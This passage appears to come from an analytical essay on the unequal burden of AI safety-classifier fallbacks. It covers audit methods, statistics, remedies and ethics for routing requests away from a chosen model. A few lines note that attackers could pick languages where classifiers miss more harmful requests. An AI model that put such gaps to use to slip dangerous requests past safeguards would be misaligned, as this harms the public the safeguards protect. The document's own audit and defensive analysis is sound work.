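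A measure of the disparity should also include the share of users who repeatedly lose their chosen model. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 users, who each send 100 harmless requests a month. Both groups have a false-positive rate of 1%, which produces 1,000 fallbacks per group. If one group's fallbacks are spread at random, only about three of its users will have five or more. If the other group's fallbacks all fall on the same 20 people, each of them loses their chosen model on 50 of their 100 requests, even though the false-positive rate is the same.

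The fourth quantity is the expected loss, which combines how often a group is diverted with how much worse the replacement is:

expected loss = false-positive rate × (accuracy of chosen model − accuracy of fallback model)

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a similar formula for criminal courts. If defendants rated high-risk get a harsher penalty, the difference in average penalty between two groups of people who don't reoffend equals the gap between the harsh and lenient penalties times the difference in false-positive rates. In that formula the two penalties are the same for everyone, but the gap between two AI models can differ from group to group, and Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Fable 5.1 that output quality varies by language.

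The accuracies that Koul measured for three varieties of English show why this matters. The last column assumes a false-positive rate of 5% for everyone:

| Variety of English | Top tier | Middle tier | Drop (points) | Correct answers lost per 100 harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.2% | 31.9% | 28.3 | 1.4 |
| Indian | 48.4% | 25.8% | 22.6 | 1.1 |
| African American | 52.3% | 32.3% | 20.0 | 1.0 |

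Speakers of African American English appear to lose the least when a router diverts their questions to the more cautious model, but only because the top model served them worse. If a router diverted 7.1% of their harmless questions and 5% of those in standard English, the two groups' expected losses would be equal. Publishing only the expected loss would hide both the higher fallback rate and the weaker service from the top model. An audit should therefore report both models' accuracies and the false-positive rate alongside the expected loss.

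Ideally, the accuracies would cover only the requests that the router diverts. An outsider can't directly measure the chosen model's accuracy on these requests, because that model never answers them. A provider can, by switching off the safeguards. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5 scored about the same as Mythos 5 where the classifiers didn't trigger and about the same as Opus 4.8 where they did. The difference in accuracy between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on the diverted requests is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much accuracy users lost.

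### An outside audit of Fable 5

One small audit shows how much an outsider can learn in this way. In June 2026, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* put 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, to Fable 5 and to Opus 4.8. There were 15 questions from each of eight subjects. Opus answered all of them, while Fable's classifiers blocked 43:

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
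|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. The design is sound in several ways. Each question ran in a separate session with the same instruction, a fixed rule defined what counted as a block, and the comparison with Opus made it unlikely that the questions were the problem.

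The sample is enough to show that the biology filter was extremely broad, but not to support every comparison in the audit. The audit's main finding is that high-school biology was blocked more often than virology, with all 15 biology questions blocked and 11 of 15 in virology. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least that large would still occur about one time in ten. The classifier blocked none of the 15 computer security questions, but the true rate could have been as high as 22%. The audit also used the first 15 questions in each subject instead of a random selection.

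### The matched-prompt test

To compare languages or dialects, an auditor can send the same harmless requests in several versions. If only the language differs, a difference in fallbacks must come from the language or from a flaw in the test. The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect harmless requests on everyday subjects and on subjects close to the guarded ones. Decide in advance which groups to compare, what counts as a fallback and which statistical test to use.
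2. Have fluent speakers write each request in every language or dialect, and have someone else check that the meaning is the same. If one version fails, drop the request in all versions.
3. Send each version in a new conversation without stored memory, in random order, so that any change in the service affects all groups alike.
4. Record which model answered and, if there was a fallback, which classifier caused it.
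5. Send the same requests directly to the fallback model. If it refuses one too, check whether the request is really harmless.
6. Compare the versions of each request with one another, then add up the results.

Anthropic's developer interface makes the fourth step fairly easy. A refusal comes with a category such as "bio" or "cyber", although the category can be blank. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) recommend using the usage record to identify the model that answered, because some fallbacks leave no marker in the answer. Inspect, a testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can set up fallbacks and report the category of a refusal. The safety router that OpenAI tested in ChatGPT in 2025 would have been much harder to audit, since ChatGPT named the active model only when a user asked.

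An auditor who repeats the same request ten times in an hour might count a single verdict ten times. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic keeps a record of the conversation's opening and may send matching requests straight to the fallback model. This applies only to requests with a fallback setting, so it is safer to leave the setting off and count refusals.

The last step is McNemar's test, which uses only the requests whose two language versions had different results. Suppose 1,000 requests exist in English and Thai, and the classifier blocks 15 in both languages, 5 only in English and 20 only in Thai. The false-positive rates are 2.0% in English and 3.5% in Thai. If language made no difference, the 25 requests with different results should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time. If the auditor treated the versions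 as two separate samples, that figure would be about 4%, which is much weaker evidence.

Professions are harder to match, because a historian's question has no equivalent in virology. An auditor can compare questions of similar difficulty from each field, as the MMLU audit roughly did, or keep the request the same and change only the user's stated job. The second method measures the effect of stating a profession, but virologists lose their chosen model mainly because of what they ask about, which this method holds constant.

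### What a provider can add

A provider can measure false positives on real requests. Suppose it handles a million requests in Hindi in a month and diverts 12,000 of them. Reviewers read a random sample of the diverted requests and judge 90% harmless. That makes about 10,800 false positives, a rate of roughly 1.1%. The provider doesn't need to review many of the other requests, since nearly all are harmless.

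Misses are much harder to find in real traffic. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier misses a tenth of those, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 undiverted requests to find ten misses. Testing the classifier on a prepared set of harmful requests in each language is more practical. This part of the audit is hard for outsiders to run because some of the requests are dangerous to circulate, and sending them could get the outsiders' accounts restricted.

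With real traffic, the provider should also compare the languages within each subject, as well as overall. If Hindi speakers ask about medicine more often than English speakers do, a higher fallback rate in Hindi may be due to the subject. Chouldechova did something similar with COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. Among people who didn't reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

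### Translation and labels

A bad translation can turn a harmless request into an alarming one. Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in their measure of language-specific safety gaps, but severe mistranslations caused some of the largest gaps. Native speakers also found large gaps on well-translated prompts whose ideas didn't carry over to the other culture. An auditor should therefore have native speakers check the requests with the largest gaps before attributing those gaps to the classifier. Translation by a language model can also make a gap look smaller, as Du and colleagues found for Tamil.

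People can also disagree about what is harmless. A question about brewing beer at home is ordinary in Germany but describes a crime in Saudi Arabia. Even a few wrong labels can distort a low false-positive rate. Suppose the true rate is 0.5% in both English and Hindi, but 1% of the Hindi requests labeled harmless are harmful, and the classifier flags 90% of those. The measured rate in Hindi would be 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate.

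Labels seem to be less reliable for non-standard writing. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), two people judged whether responses were refusals. They agreed on 89% of responses overall, but on only 75% for Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.78 overall and 0.49 for Arabizi. Deciding whether a request is harmless is probably harder than recognising a refusal.

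Native speakers can differ widely in their judgments too. Two of the Korean readers in the study by Nikkumbh and colleagues judged the same 150 answers from the original model, and one marked 26 as unsafe while the other marked 12. They agreed much better on the effect of further training, which added 26 unsafe answers by one reader's count and 27 by the other's. A strict reader and a lenient one can find the same change, as long as each reads both sets of answers. Comparisons between languages can rarely use the same readers for every language, because few people can judge Hindi, Thai and Hausa equally well. Bilingual readers who label some requests in two languages would help to reveal a difference in strictness.

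### Unrecorded groups and changing classifiers

A provider can usually detect the language of a request, but it may have no record of the user's dialect, profession or nationality. It can ask volunteers or guess from the text, but wrong guesses make the disparity look smaller. Suppose two groups of equal size have false-positive rates of 0.5% and 1.0%, and the provider assigns 20% of each group to the other. The measured rates would be 0.6% and 0.9%. The measured gap would shrink from 0.5 to 0.3 percentage points, and detecting it would take nearly three times as many requests.

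Some users are missing from the provider's records. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it let eligible business customers use the model without having their data retained, until it has a system that keeps the data under the customer's control. An audit based on stored conversations might leave out companies whose employees do much of the specialised work.

Classifiers can also change during a study. If an auditor had tested English in July 2026 and Hindi in late August, the update that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% would have made Hindi look far better treated than it was. Even tests run on the same day could have used different classifiers if they were on different platforms. According to Anthropic, the update reached its own apps and developer platform on 6 August, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's platforms to follow. An auditor should use one platform, test the groups in a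 random, mixed order and repeat a small fixed set of requests every day. If the results for that set suddenly change, the auditor should analyse the data from before and after the change separately.

### How many requests an audit needs

Rare events require large samples. To tell two false-positive rates p₁ and p₂ apart, the approximate number of harmless requests needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

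The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For rates of 0.5% and 1.0%, the formula gives

n = 7.85 × (0.004975 + 0.0099) / 0.000025 ≈ 4,700

Even with 4,700 requests per group, the auditor would expect only about 24 fallbacks in one group and 47 in the other. The required number falls quickly when fallbacks are common:

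| False-positive rates to tell apart | Harmless requests per group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.5% and 1% | 4,700 |
| 0.05% and 0.1% | 47,000 |

Matched requests can reduce these numbers. If every request that triggers a fallback in the first language also triggers one in the second, about 1,600 pairs are enough to distinguish 0.5% from 1.0%. If the results in the two languages are unrelated, pairing does not reduce the numbers. The formula assumes that each request provides independent evidence, so 100 sentences built from one template provide much less evidence than 100 different questions.

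Testing many languages increases the risk of a false alarm. If 20 languages all had the same true rate as English and the 20 comparisons were independent, there would be a 64% chance of at least one looking significantly different at the 5% level. The simplest correction divides 5% by 20 and tests each comparison at the 0.25% level, which raises the required sample from 4,700 to about 8,900 per group.

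Picking the most extreme result and testing it on the same data causes the same problem. Shihab and colleagues estimated how much accuracy perfect routing would add to the best of eight models. On one benchmark, an ordinary 95% interval was 6.6–13.6 points. When they allowed for having chosen the best model from the same data, it widened to 1.6–18.1 points. An auditor who finds that Thai has the highest fallback rate should check that result on new requests.

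### Three meanings of equal treatment

Even when the rates are known, people can disagree about what should be equal across groups. With equal fallback rates, each group would lose its chosen model equally often, whatever it asks for. With equal false-positive rates, harmless users in each group would lose it equally often. With calibration within groups, a score of 2% would correspond to a 2% chance of harm in every group.

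A dispute about COMPAS made the conflict between these criteria famous. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both claims could be right. Because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended within two years, an imperfect score that met Northpointe's criterion could not have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for the two groups.

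Her result follows from an equation linking a group's error rates to its base rate, p, the share of its requests that are harmful. Let v be the share of fallbacks that involve harmful requests:

false-positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − miss rate)

Suppose groups A and B each send 10,000 requests, of which ten are harmful in group A and 100 in group B. The provider wants a miss rate of 10% in both groups, and wants one in ten diverted requests to be harmful. To meet both targets, it catches nine harmful requests in group A and diverts 81 harmless ones with them. In group B it catches 90 and diverts 810 harmless ones. The false-positive rate is 0.8% in group A and 8.2% in group B.

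To bring group B's false-positive rate down to 0.8%, something else has to change:

| What the provider keeps equal | False-positive rate, A and B | Miss rate, A and B | Harmful share of fallbacks, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate and harmful share | 0.8% and 8.2% | 10% and 10% | 10% and 10% |
| False-positive rate and harmful share | 0.8% and 0.8% | 10% and 91% | 10% and 10% |
| Both error rates | 0.8% and 0.8% | 10% and 10% | 10% and 53% |

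Keeping the harmful share equal would let nearly all of group B's harmful requests through. Equal error rates avoid that, but a fallback in group A would then be much weaker evidence of harm than one in group B. The table shows only which combinations are arithmetically possible, and a real classifier may not be good enough to achieve the last one. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) agrees on the first combination, finding that when base rates differ, miss rates and the harmful share can both be equal only if false-positive rates are unequal.

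Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They asked for calibration within groups and for two kinds of balance: harmless cases should have the same average score in every group, and so should harmful cases. A short calculation shows the conflict. If scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of harmful requests in the group. Let x be the average score of harmless requests and y the average score of harmful ones. Then

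(1 − p)x + py = p, so x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

If harmful requests score 50% on average in both groups, harmless ones must average 0.05% in group A and 0.5% in group B. Both averages can match across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the classifier is perfect, scoring every harmless request 0% and every harmful one 100%. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a classifier can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. The result doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so replacing the classifier with human reviewers wouldn't avoid it.

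A matched-prompt test contains the same requests in every language, so base rates in the test are equal and can't explain a gap in false positives between languages. A gap could still arise if the classifier had learned that real traffic in one language contains more attacks, but a provider shouldn't assume this without evidence.

That evidence can also be biased. Chouldechova warns that recidivism data include only the reoffending that the authorities detected, and that many crimes are never solved. If a provider looks for harm mainly among requests its classifier has flagged, a group that is flagged more often will also appear to make more harmful requests. To estimate the base rate, the provider needs a random sample that includes requests the classifier let through.

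### Matching the measure to the complaint

Different complaints require different measures, and a good result on one doesn't answer the others:

| Complaint | Measure to compare between groups |
|---|---|
| "People like me lose the model more often." | Fallback rate |
| "My questions are harmless, but I get switched more often." | False-positive rate |
| "The same risk score exaggerates the danger when it's about us." | Calibration within groups |
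| "Criminals get more help in my language." | Miss rate |
| "It keeps happening to me." | Share of users with repeated fallbacks |
| "The replacement is worse for me." | Accuracy of both models, and expected loss |

For example, safety routing can be well calibrated and have a low false-positive rate by Anthropic's definition, yet still repeatedly switch a vaccine researcher away from Fable during harmless work.

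### Figures a provider would have to publish

The figures that Anthropic has used to describe its safeguards don't settle these complaints. At launch, Anthropic gave an overall ceiling of 5% of sessions. Later it announced relative reductions, such as 85% for biology, and named the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. A reduction of 85% could take a group's rate from 80% to 12%, or from 1% to 0.15%. To show who bears the burden of safety routing, a provider would have to publish:

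- the false-positive rate for each major language, subject and level of access, with the number of requests tested, counted both by the provider's own rules and by whether the request was harmless;
- the miss rate for the same groups at the same threshold;
- the share of active users in each group who had, say, three or more fallbacks in a month;
- the accuracy of the chosen model and the fallback model on the same tasks in each group;
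- the estimated share of harmful requests in each group, and how the provider chose the requests it reviewed;
- for age prediction, how many adults the system flagged, how many tried to prove their age and how many succeeded;
- a dated record of changes to the classifiers and fallback models on each platform.

Attackers could use miss rates by language to choose the language most likely to get a dangerous request through, so a provider could reasonably show these rates to an outside evaluator instead of publishing them. False-positive rates are less useful to attackers, particularly if the provider publishes them by broad group and after a delay.

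## Ways to narrow the gap and what they cost

When an audit finds that one group is switched away from its chosen model too often, the right remedy depends on the cause. A harmless request in Hindi may score high because the classifier was trained on too little Hindi, while a virologist's question scores high because the provider is deliberately cautious about the subject. More Hindi training data could help the Hindi speaker but not the virologist.

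### More data and clearer rules

Clearer rules help where harmless requests resemble harmful ones. The written rules behind *HaloGuard 1.0* divide content into 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, the developers generated harmless counterparts that keep the topic and much of the vocabulary but come from a setting such as teaching, journalism or medicine. The classifier has few false positives on standard English benchmarks, but it performs poorly in Hindi despite the detailed rules. Anthropic's August 2026 revision also combined new rules with new training data, and it kept the safeguards on professional virology in place.

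Du and colleagues ran 81 controlled training experiments on models that choose among fixed options. Adding a few thousand training examples in a language the model handled poorly reduced large accuracy losses, with diminishing returns beyond 2,000 examples. Neither more data nor retraining all of a model's parameters closed the gap.

A classifier built for particular languages may do better. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 score of 0.88 across its languages, compared with 0.89 in English. F1 combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of flags that are correct. F1 doesn't show the false-positive rate, but scores this close suggest gaps as large as HaloGuard's are avoidable.

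Good examples take money and native speakers' time, so developers look for cheaper alternatives. *CREST* (2025) trains a classifier on 13 high-resource languages, chosen from clusters of similar ones, and relies on that training to carry over to 100. *CultureGuard* (2025) uses machine translation, which can distort a text or turn an unsafe example into a safe one, so it translates each example back into English and discards those whose safety label has changed. Neither method replaces requests written by native speakers.

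### A second, more careful check

A slower classifier can recheck whatever a crude first one flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Anthropic for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one version, a light classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a model that used roughly three times as much compute, which made the decision. The final version flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. Other improvements contributed to the drop, and the figures combine all languages.

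Rechecking flagged requests with a second classifier usually shrinks the gap in percentage points but can increase the ratio between groups. Suppose the first classifier flags 10% of harmless requests in English and 30% in Thai. If the second wrongly confirms 1% of those flags in both languages, the fallback rates are 0.1% and 0.3%. If it is also less accurate in Thai and wrongly confirms 5% of the flags there, the Thai rate is 1.5%, fifteen times the English rate.

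Two classifiers work best together when they fail on different requests. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) found that only 23% of errors overlapped between two types of classifier. Its system sends a prompt to the second classifier only when the first is unsure, so it misses any harmful request that the first confidently clears. Narrowing the range that counted as unsure raised the miss rate.

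The second classifier can also consider both the harmless and harmful readings of an ambiguous request. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, start from a model that writes out the most plausible reading of each kind and then compares them. Writing them out takes time, so they trained a version that does the comparison internally. It ran 19.4 times as fast when handling one request at a time, with similar accuracy. However short the delay, Thai speakers in the example above would wait for a recheck three times as often as English speakers.

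Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, recommend sending uncertain cases in under-served languages to people who speak them. But a lopsided set of cases can make human reviewers less accurate. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, asked 226 people to classify galaxy images that an algorithm had passed to them. Participants who saw mostly one type of galaxy became less accurate on that type, possibly because they expected a more even mix. Reviewers who see mostly harmless requests might likewise start to doubt some of them.

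### Translating before scoring

A provider whose classifier works well only in English can translate each request into English first. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three commercial models that identify what a user wants, such as to set an alarm. Software acts on the model's answer if its confidence is at least 90%, and otherwise passes the request to a person. One model correctly recognised a question about the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, but its confidence was 98%, 52% and 30% respectively.

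The researchers sent 1,000 requests in each of 51 languages. Even when a model got a request right in both English and another language, the English version cleared the threshold 8.6 to 11.7 points more often on average. Translating the requests into English cut the gap to between 0.8 and 1.4 points without retraining.

Translation may help safety classification less than it helps alarm-setting, because whether a text is harmful can depend on tone and implication. Du and colleagues found that models identified a text's topic about as well in other languages as in English, but were 37 points less accurate at detecting toxicity in Swahili. A translator can lose the cues that make a joke harmless or a threat serious, and it will often be weakest in the same languages as the classifier. The provider would also have to translate attached files, and the reply as the model writes it. Translation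 would not help a security engineer who already writes in English.

### Training that penalises unequal deferral

Developers can also build fairness into the training of the router itself. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, studied models that either decide a case or pass it to another decision-maker, such as a doctor. Earlier methods charged the model a fixed price for passing a case on. Their method, called learning to defer, charges it for the other decision-maker's errors:

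loss = sum over cases of [(1 − s) × model's error + s × other decision-maker's error] + α × unfairness

Here s is 1 if the model passes the case on and 0 if it decides the case itself. The unfairness term is the average of the between-group gaps in false-positive and false-negative rates, and α is the weight on that term.

Researchers tested this on court and health records with simulated decision-makers. In one experiment, they flipped each of the decision-maker's verdicts on younger defendants with 30% probability. The trained model then passed fewer of the younger defendants' cases to the decision-maker and more of the older defendants' cases.

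In safety routing, the fallback model takes the place of the second decision-maker. If the fallback is much worse in Bangla than in English, a router trained this way would divert a Bangla request only at a higher risk of harm than an English one. But a developer would have to change the unfairness term to penalise differences in the router's own false-positive rates. Madras and colleagues penalised unequal errors in the final decisions, and a needless fallback can burden a user even if the final answer is correct.

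Some later methods achieve fairness by abstaining more. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) rejects predictions that look unfair as well as uncertain ones, which reduces disparities among the remaining predictions. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) lets the designer choose an abstention rate for each group, but assumes that someone will handle the rejected cases accurately and fairly. A safety router that copied these methods could send more people to the fallback model to make its routing fairer.

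Without a fairness term, models can defer disproportionately often on the kinds of cases that are rare in their training data. Pesenti and colleagues tested three standard methods on chest X-rays, where one of two classes made up 3.2% of the training images. When the methods deferred about 10% of all cases, they deferred 38% to 48% of the rare class. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) found that abstention reduced errors overall but didn't balance predictions between demographic groups.

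A router can satisfy a penalty by diverting more of group A's harmless requests rather than fewer of group B's, or by becoming noisier for everyone, which Sahoo and colleagues checked for. Group DRO, which trains for the worst-served group, could have similar side effects. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* adds that existing methods usually check only broad groups. Fallback rates could therefore be equal across languages while nurses who write in Hindi are still diverted too often.

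### Separate thresholds

A provider could also give group B its own threshold. In the invented two-group example, a 1% threshold diverts 1.2% of group A's harmless requests and 7.3% of group B's. The threshold lies 2.27 standard deviations above group A's average score. The same distance above group B's average is

−7.5 + 2.27 × 2 = −2.96

in log-odds, or a probability of about 5%. With that threshold, group B also loses its chosen model on 1.2% of its harmless requests.

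The extra harm can be calculated if the scores are well calibrated, because about 2% of the requests scored at 2% are then harmful, and so on. For every 100,000 harmless requests from each group, there would be about 103 harmful ones from group A and 409 from group B:

| Thresholds, A and B | Needless fallbacks, A and B | Harmful requests let through, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 1% | 1,200 and 7,300 | 80 and 119 |
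| 1% and 5% | 1,200 and 1,200 | 80 and 248 |
| 0.3% and 1% | 7,300 and 7,300 | 50 and 119 |

A 1% threshold means that the provider considers a miss 99 times as bad as a needless fallback. Raising group B's threshold to equalize the rates would spare about 6,200 harmless requests from fallback but let through nearly 130 more harmful ones, which the provider would consider as bad as 12,700 needless fallbacks. Lowering group A's threshold to 0.3% would also equalize the rates, with about half the net harm by the same weighting, so a cautious provider might choose to make group A's service worse.

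If the classifier exaggerates the danger of group B's requests, a higher threshold for that group can correct the error. For example, if the classifier overstates the odds of harm about fivefold, a group B request scored at 5% has a real risk of about 1%, so a 5% threshold for group B sets the same standard as a 1% threshold for group A.

Developers need labelled data to find out whether a language needs such a correction. Du and colleagues used 500 labelled examples per language to rescale their models' confidence, which reduced average calibration error from 4.1% to 2.9%. But rescaling doesn't change how a model ranks requests. Yao and colleagues gave each language its own threshold, aiming for a 5% error rate among accepted answers, and the models' acceptance rate was still 17 to 19 percentage points higher for English requests than the average for other languages.

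### The choice of language and the reply from better classifiers

Anyone can choose the language of a request, so a laxer threshold in one language weakens the safeguard overall. With both thresholds at 1%, the system catches about 23 of group A's 103 harmful requests. If group B's threshold were 5% and the senders of those requests switched to group B's language, the system would catch only about three, assuming the requests' scores stayed the same. A threshold that suits a language's current traffic could also become too lax if more attackers began using that language.

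The objection has less force where users can't freely choose their group. Trusted access, for example, relaxes the rules only after checking who someone is. Some harms also stay within a language, since a scam aimed at Hausa speakers usually has to be in Hausa. But a laxer threshold for Hausa exposes the people it was meant to help to more of these scams. Sabadin and colleagues similarly argue that making a system less sensitive to avoid false positives on a dialect also protects the dialect's speakers less.

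Moving HaloGuard's threshold for Hindi would only trade false positives for missed harmful prompts, or the reverse, whereas a better classifier can reduce one error without increasing the other. If HaloGuard's Hindi scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, their averages are only about one standard deviation apart. A classifier that separated them by 2.3 standard deviations could lower false positives to the English level without missing more harmful prompts, and attackers would gain nothing by switching to Hindi.

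Stronger classifiers don't always improve where the need is greatest. Sabadin and colleagues tested three classifiers on hateful statements without slurs and on harmless statements that resembled hate. Averaged over nine languages, the chance that a hateful statement scored higher than a harmless one rose from 65% with the smallest classifier to 81% with both larger ones. In Arabic it rose only from 55% to 59%, and in Hindi written in Latin letters it stayed at 54%, barely better than guessing. The classifiers were built to judge requests to chatbots, not hate speech, so the scores may understate their usual performance. All three researchers have ties to a company that sells harm-detection systems, though they tested none of its products.

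### Clarifying questions and quick appeals

Sometimes the classifier lacks information that the user could easily supply. If someone asks how to kill a process, the system could ask whether they mean a computer program, and then answer only about that. The user's answer clarifies the request without the system having to verify who they are.

Asking about the user's purpose is less helpful, because people can lie. Suppose a request has a 2% risk and the threshold is 1%. An answer would bring the risk below the threshold only if harmful users were at most about half as likely as honest ones to give it. With a threshold of 0.1%, they would have to be at most about one-twentieth as likely. Harmful users can easily type "I work on vaccines", so that answer could hardly meet the stricter standard without further evidence. People who write less fluently may also find it harder to sound convincing,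 so asking could create a new disparity.

Sargeant and colleagues examine a similar alternative for officials who use AI predictions. The system shows an uncertain prediction with a yellow warning flag instead of withholding it. They argue that this is legally preferable in the UK because it preserves access to the prediction, but they are unsure whether it leads to better decisions. A safety router could similarly let the chosen model answer with a warning. That might suit low-stakes subjects, but a warning wouldn't stop someone seeking help with a weapon.

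An appeal can correct any kind of mistaken fallback, but only after the fallback has happened. Someone in the middle of a conversation needs a decision within seconds, so in practice another automated check would have to decide the appeal. A human review that takes a day could still help a researcher whose project will run for months. But human review requires a stranger to read the request, which may deter people with medical or legal questions.

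Providers can use successful appeals as training data, but this can widen the gap if some groups appeal less often. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 mistaken fallbacks, and users appeal 20% of them in group A but only 5% in group B. If the provider retrains the classifier on these appeals alone, it will have 200 corrections from group A and 50 from group B. The provider could offset this by reviewing a random sample of fallbacks from each group, whether or not anyone appealed.

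### What the provider has to know about its users

Most of these remedies can run without a record of each user's group, although the provider still needs group labels to check whether they work:

| Remedy | Group information needed in use | Group information needed to build it |
|---|---|---|
| More data and clearer rules | None | Language and subject of the examples |
| Second classifier | None | None |
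| Translation | Language of each request | None |
| Penalty for unequal deferral | None if the router doesn't use group labels | Group of each training example |
| Separate thresholds | Group of each request or user | Labelled requests from each group |
| Clarifying question | None, but the answer may reveal it | None |
| Appeal | None, but the evidence may reveal it | None |

Madras and colleagues assumed the group was known, and one version of their method set separate thresholds for each group. The provider needs less information if only the training process uses group labels. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) tests this approach by hiding group identity from the predictor and using it only in the fairness penalty and the audit. A provider could then collect labels from volunteers instead of classifying every customer.

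Separate thresholds, by contrast, require the running service to label each request or user. Software can usually detect a language, but even that label can be too broad. One classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested flagged fewer harmless statements in romanised Hindi than in any of the other ten languages, but it also missed 77% of the hateful statements in romanised Hindi. If a provider raised the threshold for all Hindi to help people who write in the standard script, the classifier could miss even more of them.

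Dialect, race and nationality are harder to establish. The provider must ask for private information or guess it from the way someone writes, and people who don't fit the pattern will get the wrong threshold. Some users may prefer an occasional needless fallback to having a company record their ethnicity. The fallbacks may also reveal a user's group. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) warns that patterns of deferral in a loan system could leak demographic information. If thresholds differed by group, an employer with access to a worker's conversation logs might be able to infer which group the provider had assigned the worker to.

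## Whether an unequal burden can be justified

Even after a provider improves its classifier and adds an appeal, some groups will still be switched away from their chosen model over harmless requests more often than others. People who accept this and people who object disagree about how much danger the fallbacks prevent, who should bear the burden and who should decide. Discrimination law addresses some of the same disagreements, but only for certain groups and certain services.

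### A rare catastrophe against many small losses

The case for precaution starts from the premise that missing a dangerous request could do far more harm than a needless fallback, which usually gives someone a weaker answer. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 could give a malicious actor biological capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". Anthropic also cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

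Suppose a broad filter diverts 10 million more harmless requests a year than a narrow one, and each fallback costs the user 50 cents in time and quality, for a total of $5 million a year. If a biological attack would do $1 trillion of damage, the broad filter is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of an attack by at least one in 200,000. Nobody could measure an effect that small, but a cautious provider wouldn't want to assume it doesn't exist.

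This test is too easy, because almost any restriction would pass it. The calculation also assumes that every loss is small, but Anthropic itself believes AI's greatest opportunity to do good is in biology and medicine. Suppose the broad filter also delayed a drug so long that 1,000 people died, and we value each life at $10 million. The loss would then be about $10 billion, and to justify it the filter would have to lower the yearly chance of an attack by one in 100. The case for precaution is therefore weakest for professional researchers, although vetted access to Mythos reduces their losses.

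Anthropic also has an argument that doesn't depend on guessing probabilities. It says the alternative to a broad filter was to hold Fable 5 back from everyone for weeks or months. Biologists would have used an Opus model for biology either way, so they lost little from the filter compared with a delay, and everyone else got Fable sooner.

This argument is a good defence of the launch if Anthropic really would have waited, but a weak one for keeping a restriction after work on a better filter has ended. Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguards two months after launch but still deliberately blocks professional virology, and that restriction has to be justified by the danger of virology itself.

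### The people who bear the loss

The fairness objection is about how the losses are distributed, even if the total is small. The models that Hossen and colleagues tested were already less accurate in Bangla than in English. If a safety router also diverts Bangla speakers more often, they face a second disadvantage. A Bangla-speaking student has no more to do with biological weapons than an English-speaking one. Since everyone benefits from preventing an attack, it seems unfair to divert some people to a more cautious model much more often than others.

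A defender of the router can reply that nearly all users are innocent, whatever language they write in, so innocence alone doesn't show who should bear the burden. A provider could also equalise the diversion rates by diverting more English requests, which wouldn't help Bangla speakers.

The provider could share the burden without diverting every group at the same rate, by paying for better training data in Bangla or compensating the people it diverts most. Anthropic's free and discounted subscriptions for scientists are a little like compensation, though many biologists don't qualify.

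The objection is also stronger for some groups than for others. People who write in a low-resource language often get worse service to begin with and can't easily switch to another language. Many biologists and penetration testers have well-funded employers that can apply for trusted access. They may have a serious complaint about lost work, but the burden usually doesn't add to an existing disadvantage.

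### Competent adults and their choice of model

Some of the subscribers who objected to ChatGPT's safety router in 2025 argued that adults should choose the model that suits them. John Stuart Mill gave the classic version of this argument in *On Liberty* (1859), where he wrote that society may restrain adults to protect others, but not for their own good. On this view, a provider may stop Fable from helping with a pathogen, but it shouldn't pick a calmer model for a widow who wants to talk about her husband. She can probably predict more accurately than a classifier what kind of reply will comfort her.

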